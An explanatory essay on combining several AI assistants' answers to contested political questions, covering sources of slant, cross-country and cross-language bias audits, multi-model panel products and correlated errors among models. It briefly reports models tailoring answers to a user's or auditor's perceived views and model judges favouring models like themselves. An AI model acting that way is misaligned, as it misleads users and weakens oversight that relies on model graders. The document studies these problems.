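# Combining the answers of several AI assistants on contested questions

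## What it means to ask several assistants the same question

An AI assistant is a language model that a company offers to the public to answer questions, together with its training, instructions and any search tools. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the assistant from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree about the facts, the values or both. Assistants often answer such questions differently, so some users ask several and compare the answers.

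Software can now automatically send one question to a panel (the set of assistants that receive it) and apply an aggregation rule, which combines their answers into one result. Whether that result is more balanced than a single answer depends on how the assistants acquired their perspectives and on what "balanced" means.

### Where a perspective enters an assistant

Developers start by collecting a very large corpus of text, mostly web pages, and training a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The English part of FineWeb, a public corpus of this kind, has more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody picks the pages one by one, so the corpus contains whatever perspectives are common and free to copy.

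Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. In English, these outlets supply well under 1% of all pages. Within that share, outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% of pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump happened mostly because independent outlets had begun to block the programs that copy the web. State media make up a far larger share in languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur.

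Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They used Llama 2 13b, a small model from Meta whose inner settings researchers can alter, and continued its training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did a version trained further on ordinary Chinese web text. The version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Commercial assistants are much larger, and their makers don't disclose the training text, so the experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers but not how much it does so in the products people use.

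After this stage, a model can continue text but is poor at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on example exchanges, a step called fine-tuning. Then people, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and more training makes the preferred kind more likely. Whoever writes the examples and judges the pairs helps decide what counts as a good answer to a political question.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used an automatic classifier to sort training documents by political leaning. In the corpora behind three open models, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. For one of the three, OLMo 3, they could also examine data from later training stages, where the ratio was 6.3 to one in the fine-tuning data and 4.5 to one in the preference data, though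 political documents were rarer (about 2.5%, against 5.4% in the earlier corpora). Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data and the positions of the models were closely correlated, with an average of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. This doesn't prove that the data caused the models' leaning, but the Llama experiment makes that explanation easier to believe.

Companies also give a finished model written instructions on tone, topics to avoid and how to handle politics. Users seldom see these instructions, and companies can change them without retraining the model. Waight and colleagues describe a case in which xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic. Governments can also influence models' answers. China's regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, as *Political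 censorship in large language models originating from China* describes.

Finally, an assistant with search tools writes its answer from documents it fetches, so it can pick up a perspective within seconds of the question. Li and colleagues put 720 questions about 251 disputed territories to four models and supplied articles from the claimant countries' state media. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles were supplied, and moved most when the articles were in English and written for foreign readers. The four models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and current ones may be harder to sway.

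### Facts, values and mixtures

Contested questions differ in what it would take to settle them. Some are disputes about facts, such as whether the virus that causes Covid-19 first reached people through a laboratory accident. That question has a true answer, even if investigators never establish it. Others are disputes about values, such as whether it is wrong to kill animals for food. Two people can agree on all the facts about farming and what a pig can feel, and still disagree about whether the killing is wrong.

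Most political questions mix facts and values. One example is whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Economists dispute the factual part, which is how many jobs a given rise would eliminate. Even if they agreed on a figure, voters would still have to decide how many lost jobs to accept in return for higher pay for those who keep theirs, which labour-market studies can't settle.

How much a reader can learn from a panel's agreement depends on the kind of question. If four assistants agree about the origin of a virus, that may be some evidence of where it came from, provided they do not all repeat the same mistake. If all four agree that eating meat is wrong, the reader learns something about how companies train assistants but very little about whether eating meat is wrong.

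### From several answers to one result

Before there are any answers to combine, someone has to choose the panel of assistants and the wording and language of the question. A position that no member of the panel is inclined to express will not appear later by itself. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of answers about the war in Ukraine changed with the language of the question in all three models studied. Asking a panel only in English therefore loses some of the variety its members could have supplied.

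Anyone collecting the answers also has to choose how many to take from each model, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. To get a stable measure of each model's politics, Ceron and colleagues varied the wording and instructions for each of 239 political statements and repeated every version 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A consumer tool typically takes one answer from each model and treats it as that model's view.

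There are four main ways to combine the assistants' answers. A vote selects the answer that most of them gave, and an average does the same job for numbers, such as probability estimates. Side-by-side display shows every answer in full and lets the reader compare them. Merging uses another model, the synthesizer, to read the answers and write one text from them, choosing what to keep. In a debate, the assistants read and criticise one another's answers, then revise their own before the final result. Products often use two of these methods in sequence.

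The tool then shows the result, and in doing so it can keep or discard information. A reader who sees only "yes" learns less than one who sees that three assistants said yes and one said no. A reader who can also open the dissenting answer can find out why that assistant disagreed.

### What "balanced" can mean

People who ask for a balanced answer may want accuracy, viewpoint coverage or freedom from slant. An answer is accurate if its factual statements are true and it is no more confident than the evidence allows. Its viewpoint coverage is the share of the reasonable positions on a question that it represents to the satisfaction of those who hold them. Slant is an assistant's consistent tendency to favour one side in what its answers say, omit or stress.

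An answer can be accurate but fail on coverage. Suppose someone asks what happened to Crimea in 2014, and the assistant replies that the authorities there held a referendum in March and that Russia has governed the peninsula ever since. Both statements are true, but the answer leaves out Ukraine's position that Russia seized Ukrainian territory illegally. If the assistant regularly leaves out that side, it also has a slant. Even a single verb can slant an answer. In the articles that Li and colleagues collected, Russian state media wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

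The reverse failure, false balance, is also common. It means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. For example, an answer that gives equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism and to the evidence that they do not misleads the reader about the facts.

The territorial-dispute experiment is relevant to panels because it tested the effect of mixing rival sources. In one condition, the models could draw only on the state media of the country whose language the question was in. In another, they drew on the pooled state media of every country with a claim. With the pool, answers were more consistent across languages and depended less on which claimant's language the question was in. But they also agreed least with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues used as their measure of factual accuracy. Wikipedia is an imperfect measure of who owns a disputed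 territory, since that is partly a question of law and values, but the result suggests that improving one of the three kinds of balance does not necessarily improve the others.

Coverage is hard to score because it depends on which opinions count as "reasonable". Ceron and colleagues consider true political neutrality impossible for a language model, because giving every opinion equal room would include giving room to the defence of Nazism. Someone has to decide which opinions count, and two people who decide differently will score the same answer differently.

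### The tools and what their makers promise

Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) records that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, posted a small free program called LLM Council in November 2025. VentureBeat describes how it works. The program sends the user's question to four models, by default GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. In something like a vote, each model then ranks the others' answers for accuracy and insight, with the names removed. Finally, a "chairman" model, Gemini 3 by default, reads the question, the answers and the rankings, and merges the answers into one reply.

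Karpathy made no promises about the program, not even that he would maintain the code. When he used it to read books, the models kept ranking GPT-5.1 best and Claude worst, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. VentureBeat takes this as a hint that models share tastes that people do not. The evidence is one reader's impression, but the concern is reasonable for any tool in which models grade models.

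Perplexity, which sells AI search, launched Model Council in February 2026. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), the company said it did so because leading models are strong at different tasks and users cannot easily tell which to pick. CIOL reports that the feature runs a question through three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A separate synthesizer resolves conflicts where it can and writes one answer that marks where the models agree and disagree. At launch, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use Model Council.

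The suggested uses are investment research, large personal decisions, brainstorming and checking facts. Perplexity comes closest to promising balance when, according to CIOL, it warns that some models lean towards particular perspectives and offers visible disagreement as the remedy. The accompanying advice is to move faster when the models agree and dig deeper when they don't. Digging deeper when they disagree is sound, but moving faster when they agree assumes that the models would not all be wrong, or all lean, in the same direction.

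Microsoft followed on 30 March 2026 with two features for Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot assistant. A Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) announced them in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. In one, Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. According to Microsoft's help page, both full reports stay available, so a reader can check the summary against them. The same page says that only members of an early-access programme can use the feature.

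The same announcement reports a 7-point benchmark gain for Critique, in which one model drafts a report and another reviews it, but gauravanand gives no score for Council. The benchmark has "Objectivity" in its full name, but its graders score factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citations, so a report could do well on all four and still favor one side.

Smaller products come closer to taking a vote among models. According to Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*, the mobile app OneAnswerAI queries OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models and accepts only information supported by a consensus of the three. This is a sensible way to filter out invented dates and false citations, but on the minimum wage it could remove a respectable argument because only one model mentioned it.

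These tools also use models from a narrow range of companies. Every model in LLM Council's default list, the examples for Perplexity's Model Council, Microsoft's pair and OneAnswerAI's trio comes from an American company. LLM Council's users can add a Chinese or European model by editing one line of code, but they have to think of doing so themselves.

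## How assistants differ by country, company and language

The tools that combine assistants mostly use American models, so the variety they capture depends mainly on how much those models differ from one another. The more assistants differ between countries, the more variety these tools miss.

### Describing political figures in six languages

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how favourable each description was. The models came from the United States, Europe, Israel, China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

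Buyl and colleagues first gave each model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supports. They explain in the study's preprint that they avoided political questionnaires, which researchers had usually used, because answers to such direct questions change with small changes in wording and may not reflect ordinary use.

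The researchers used 61 tags to label the causes each person supported or opposed, then averaged the ratings for each tag. Two dimensions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in these averages. One ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism (54.7%), and the other from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world (11.3%). Anyone choosing a panel can look for models at different points on each dimension.

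Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. They were less favourable to people associated with equality, human rights, peace and minority groups, whom Western models rated relatively highly. American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese disagreed most sharply about particular people. The Chinese models rated Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Soviet leaders higher, with a few exceptions, while the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher.

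Models from the same country also differed significantly. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to people associated with economic planning. Baidu's model also leaned further towards China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba also wants users abroad. One Chinese model on a panel therefore can't represent the others.

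Changing the language had much the same effect as changing the region. On average, models were more critical of the West in Russian than in other languages, and harsher on critics of China in Chinese. Their English, French and Spanish answers were similar. For *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The test has 62 statements and scores economic and social views separately. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages, though some varied much more than others. For Aya-Expanse 32B, 53 of the 91 pairs of languages differed significantly on the social scale, compared with 16 for the smallest Qwen model. A bilingual user can therefore get some variety from a single assistant by asking in both languages.

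The study by Buyl and colleagues has some weaknesses. Each model graded its own writing, so the study could miss the slant of a model that treats flattering language as neutral. The ratings are also relative to an average, so they show that models differ but not which of them is neutral. Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral standpoint exists. The models also date from 2024, and the American ones included GPT-4o and Grok 1.5. Later tests put Gemini and Grok in very different positions.

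### Taking sides in international disputes

How a model describes politicians is only indirect evidence of how it will answer questions about a dispute. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models directly about 24 issues, many of them in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They worded each question three ways and took the majority answer.

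All nine models gave the same answer on 11 issues. They sided with Ukraine in the war that Russia launched in 2022, with the Palestinians against Israel, and with Greece against Turkey over the Aegean islands. They also agreed that American foreign policy is imperialist. A user who consulted all nine would see no disagreement on these issues, although informed people disagree about several of them.

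DeepSeek was the only model to answer that China respects minority rights, that it is not violating human rights in Xinjiang, and that its position in the South China Sea is justified. It also supported China's rule in Tibet, as did Gemini and Mistral 7B, a small model from a French company. On questions that did not involve China, DeepSeek disagreed with the majority only once, when it sided with Russia in its dispute with Japan over the Kuril islands. In this test, adding DeepSeek to a panel of American models would have added the Chinese government's position on questions about China and very little else.

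Mistral was the only model to assign Crimea to Russia, but this answer is weaker evidence of a political leaning because Mistral's answers changed easily. Alali and colleagues varied the questions in four ways: they added an argument for the opposing side, added arguments for both sides, reversed the question (asking whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified") and translated it. At least one of these changes altered Mistral's stance on 19 of the 24 issues, compared with five for Grok 3 mini. DeepSeek kept four of its five pro-China stances under all four changes.

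The nine models' answers changed under at least one method in 98 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (45%). Reversing the question changed the answer in 27 of the 216 (12.5%), and translation changed it in 30 of the 126 that the researchers could test (24%). When the two countries in a dispute spoke different languages, the model switched sides between those languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. Some questions offered only two answers, such as "Russia" and "Ukraine", so the models took sides more often than they might in ordinary use.

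In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used more natural material, posts on X by politicians from ruling and opposition parties. They asked nine models to reply to the posts, comment on them or say whether they supported them. Most models supported Ukrainian posts, opposed posts from Russia's ruling party and preferred US Democrats to Republicans. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4% of the Russian ruling party's posts and opposed 17%. It supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2%. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any group's posts, including Palestinian ones, but this looks more like a tendency to agree than a political position.

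A model can also be slanted without openly taking a side, by applying double standards. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models for this with 61 invented incidents involving violations of international law. Each model analysed every incident twice, the second time with the aggressor and victim swapped. If a model applies the same standard to an attack by Russia on Ukraine and an identical attack by Ukraine on Russia, its two analyses should match. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each pair of analyses on wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, and scored the differences from 0 to 15 in total.

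All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional countries or real ones without recent conflicts. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. The two Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved, with unevenness scores 1.63 and 2.43 points higher than on other conflicts and tensions. This difference was at most 0.55 for the other models, including MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese and had a high unevenness score overall.

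Much of Qwen's unevenness came from rejecting a scenario for one country but accepting it for the other. The 122B model did this in 22.3% of the pairs about conflict or tension. A reader would have trouble noticing this double standard in a single answer, because it appears only when someone asks the same question with the countries swapped. Comparing several assistants helps only if at least one of them treats the case differently.

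### Left and right among American assistants

In the United States, arguments about slant mostly concern party politics, and people often expect a model to share its owner's views. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested how ordinary Americans perceive models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

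*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats and Republicans agreed on this, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

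Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later run with major models released by late summer 2025, people rated Grok the most left-leaning. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had promised to make Grok politically neutral and often complained about "woke" AI. Gemini was the only major model that people did not rate as noticeably left-leaning.

These ratings are useful for questions of value, where no measurement can show which answer is correct, but much less useful for questions of fact. If enough people reject the evidence on vaccines, an accurate answer about vaccine safety will look slanted to them. Hall acknowledges this problem in Harrison's article, saying that neutrality is "not a panacea".

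Other tests of Grok gave more mixed results. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes. On the Political Compass, Grok had moved right since earlier tests, but a Pew Research Center quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but scored on the left in both quizzes. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, was firmly conservative in both.

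*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of six newer models. Schaul reused the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study but asked for answers of at most 30 words, then classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

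The result for Arya is surprising because Brookings had found it the most conservative chatbot. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. The test format may also matter, because training a model to choose "strongly agree" on a quiz does not necessarily change the arguments it produces in its own words.

OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit probably made some answers more one-sided, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit.

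The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained a factual error, and Grok's error rate was almost 52%.

| Source | What the models did | Grok | Gemini |
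|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | Described political figures | More favourable to nationalist figures | More favourable to progressive figures |
| Harrison | Answered policy questions, which Americans rated | xAI's models second most left-leaning | Google's models close to neutral |
| Hall | Same method, later models | Most left-leaning | Not noticeably left-leaning |
| Brookings | Took two political quizzes | Moved right on one, left of centre on the other | Refused to answer |
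| The Star | Answered news questions | Biased answers mostly leaned right | Biased answers leaned left |
| Schaul | Answered policy questions in 30 words | Most right-leaning answers of any model, but more left-leaning ones | Usually gave both sides |

Some of these differences arise because companies replaced their models between tests, and some because the tests measure different things. Either way, a company's reputation is a poor guide to what its model will add to a panel. Someone who includes Grok for a conservative view may get another left-leaning answer on many policy questions. But The Decoder notes that Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public position.

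### What a model will argue on request

Most of these tests measure what models answer by default. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measured how far models will go when asked for a particular political view. The title stands for "political Overton windows"; an Overton window is the range of ideas that people in a society consider acceptable to express. The researchers told 27 models to adopt extreme political roles, such as a right-wing authoritarian, and to write short essays on the Political Compass statements. Another model graded the essays, and the researchers used the grades to calculate how much of the compass each model covered.

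Fewer than a third of the models covered more than half of the political compass. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67%, while DeepSeek-R1 covered about 1%, staying near the centre whatever role it was given. GPT-5 mini was well to the left by default but covered 62% when given other roles. Coverage also grew over time in some model families, from less than 2% for Llama 2 to about half for Llama 4.

A model's default answer can be a poor guide to what else it could say. A user who wants the best case for several positions might get more variety by asking one flexible model to argue each of them than by asking several models for their default answers. But most models would not write convincingly authoritarian essays, or essays that combined right-wing economics with liberal social views, and adding more such models to a panel wouldn't supply them. The range of positions a model will argue also doesn't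 show how good its arguments are.

### Where the differences come from

Training text is one likely cause, as the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests. Alali and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the models that switched sides after translation. A question in Turkish probably makes a model rely more on Turkish text, much of which supports Turkey's position.

Training text in different languages doesn't easily explain why two Chinese models differ when both answer in Chinese, or two American models when both answer in English. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour. It also finds that the language of the prompt amplifies this bias. The Llama experiment is compatible with these findings, since text can shift a model's politics even if later training shifts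 them more.

xAI's changes to Grok are a clear example of a later decision. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low birth rates. A *New York Times* comparison, also described by Brookings, found that Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions had moved right between May and July. Yet Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning model in the run that covered releases up to late summer. The simplest explanation is that xAI changed Grok's answers on some subjects and left its general leaning in place.

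Companies can also reduce slant across many subjects by telling their models to be neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that this instruction made answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, and that people of all political leanings thought unslanted answers were better. This suggests that some differences between assistants are choices their makers could quickly reverse, so a varied panel may not stay varied after the next update.

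Governments influence those choices. DeepSeek's firm positions on Tibet and the South China Sea fit China's rules on politically sensitive content. Still, Qwen, MiniMax and Baidu's model differ enough to show that the rules leave companies some discretion.

In the United States, President Trump signed an order in July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It restricts federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", which puts pressure on companies but does not dictate what they may offer the public. Brookings notes that the order defines ideological bias broadly, including concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. So far the order seems to have had little effect on default answers. Brookings found no meaningful move to the right among mainstream chatbots other than Grok, and most of the models in Schaul's test still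 leaned left almost a year after the order.

If such pressure did work, it could make a panel less useful. If several companies adopted one government's definition of neutrality, their assistants would give more similar answers, and a user might mistake the similarity for independent agreement. Buyl and colleagues make the related argument that regulators should worry less about enforcing neutrality and more about preventing a few models from dominating, because a range of competing models is healthier than an official definition of the centre.

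### Doubts about the audits

Critics argue, with a lot of evidence, that these tests measure the wording of questions more than the politics of models. Osman and colleagues gave 2,000 cases to Gemma 3 12B in three formats: multiple choice, a direct reply and a comment on a quoted post. The multiple-choice format produced a clear stance in 1,460 cases, and all three formats agreed in only 48.9% of those. The researchers checked a sample of the disagreements by hand and found that many involved a weakly expressed opinion, which can easily become a neutral answer in another format.

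A good test therefore has to measure the effect of wording separately. When Abboud and colleagues changed only the opening sentence of a prompt, the answers differed a good deal. Swapping two countries in conflict or tension added another 1.24 points, compared with 0.57 for fictional and uncontested countries. Gurgurov and colleagues tried 11 wordings in each language and found that, for the Aya-Expanse models, wording had little effect and language had a large one. Wording thus accounts for much of the variation in individual answers, but some slant remains after researchers allow for it.

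Using one model to grade another is also a problem because, as Hall reports, models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Abboud and colleagues checked their grader against two people on a random sample of answers. The grader's agreement with them was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.81. The grader's level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of answers, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is slanted.

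Models may also adjust their answers to the person who seems to be asking, which is harder to rule out. A question that looks like part of a political quiz may suggest a researcher or a journalist, and a model that tends to please users may give the answer that such a person would like. The audit would then measure the model's guess about the auditor, and a conservative user in an ordinary conversation might get quite a different answer. Abboud and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models tended to align their answers with the user's political background.

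Abboud and colleagues told models the user's nationality. This often changed the answers, but the average movement towards the user's country was small, and statistically significant for only one of the seven models. The experiment tested stated nationality in legal scenarios, and models may respond differently to party loyalty or to an identity they infer from someone's phrasing. The objection therefore remains serious for tests of left and right. It also matters for anyone who consults a panel, because if every assistant adapts to the same user, their answers may all shift in that user's direction, and asking more assistants will not correct the shift.

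## How alike the assistants are despite their different makers

Two assistants can disagree about Tibet and still give the same wrong date for a treaty or leave out the same facts, so a user can't tell from their political differences how often they make the same mistakes. Measuring this overlap in errors takes some care, since accurate models agree mostly because they are right.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

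Suppose two models whose errors are independent each answer 90% of a test correctly. Both will be right on about 81% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on about 1%. High agreement between good models therefore doesn't show that they are especially alike. The simplest way to correct for this is to measure how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used published answers from more than 350 models on two leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers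 at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, most questions had ten options, and models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Having different makers reduced shared errors less than one might hope. After Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy, two models from the same company on Helm agreed in error only about 2 percentage points more than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more there: a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed in error with others about 5.5 points more. On the Hugging Face board, sharing a company or a basic design each added about 7 points, and accuracy added less. On both boards, the pairs that agreed most in error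 tended to be pairs of accurate models, the ones people would want on a panel.

Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement that close is hard to explain unless the models share some component, so assistants from different companies may not always be different models.

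Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, a task with no official answer, and compared some of the ratings with a person's. Models from different companies tended to deviate from the human rating in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65. This task is closer to a contested question than a school test is, but the figure is probably too high, because if the human rater was unusually harsh about one résumé, every model would seem too generous.

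### What to count as chance

All these comparisons depend on a baseline, which is the agreement expected from unrelated models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that the usual baselines are too simple because they ignore how hard each question is. Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that every model gets them right, and half are so hard that every model has an even chance. Each model would average 75%. A baseline that uses only those scores predicts that two models will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of questions, but two unrelated models would actually do so on 75%.

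Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that gave every answer option its own difficulty, so a tempting wrong option counted as hard to reject. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted.

A second experiment showed that this correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models no longer seemed alike, because the method treated every mistake they shared as a sign of a hard question. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data can't show whether the models are really alike, because all the models in it may be too similar for the method to detect what they share. In the more varied Hugging Face data, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers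 and families rather than their skills, which is better evidence of real similarity.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each read 400 pairs of answers and picked the better one. All three matched the reference choice 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When the researchers included three Gemini models, the average correlation between models from different companies was 0.42, close to the 0.40 among the Gemini models.

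Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed these correlations on the main test. On a second test, which used comparisons from safety research, it lowered them from 0.42 to 0.38. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the mistakes of weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This adjustment would miss questions that mislead only strong models, so the result weakens the objection about difficulty but doesn't fully answer it.

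Some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers marked wrong by a faulty answer key, which would make accurate models look alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible cause of models sharing wrong answers on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of these questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, or 67%, compared with an expected 31% after allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. Fifteen questions is a very small sample. The models were confident in their shared mistakes, so a user could not have spotted them by looking for signs of uncertainty.

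The right baseline depends on what one wants to know. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates it for each pair from how all the other models answered the same question. This is a good way to find two models that are unusually close, but it leaves out the mistakes that nearly every model makes, which are the ones a reader who consults a panel needs to know about. If four assistants all choose the same tempting wrong answer, a vote among them will confirm it and mislead the reader, whether the cause was their training or the question.

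Shared mistakes also occur outside standard tests. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no items about the features of 300 writing systems to four models, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in an earlier study. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events lead all forecasters to make similar errors, but the gap is large enough that three models' forecasts probably contain much less independent information than three people's.

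### Models that judge other models

Several of the tools that combine assistants use one model to rank or judge the others' answers. Kim and colleagues tested how shared mistakes affect such judgments by using one model's answers in place of the official key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own company or family.

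Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. They measured similarity as agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of each model's confidence.

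All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves. Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks after controlling for accuracy, which tends to be closer among similar models. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

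These judges were open-weight models from 2024, and they were checking facts. If newer models behave the same way on contested questions, an assistant with an unusual but well-argued position will rank low in a council of similar models. Hiding the assistants' names, as LLM Council does, would not prevent this, because the judge responds to the answer's content.

### Open-ended answers

People usually ask an assistant for an explanation, an argument or some ideas rather than the answer to a multiple-choice question, and many different answers would be acceptable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity near 1 means that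 two texts have almost the same meaning by this measure.

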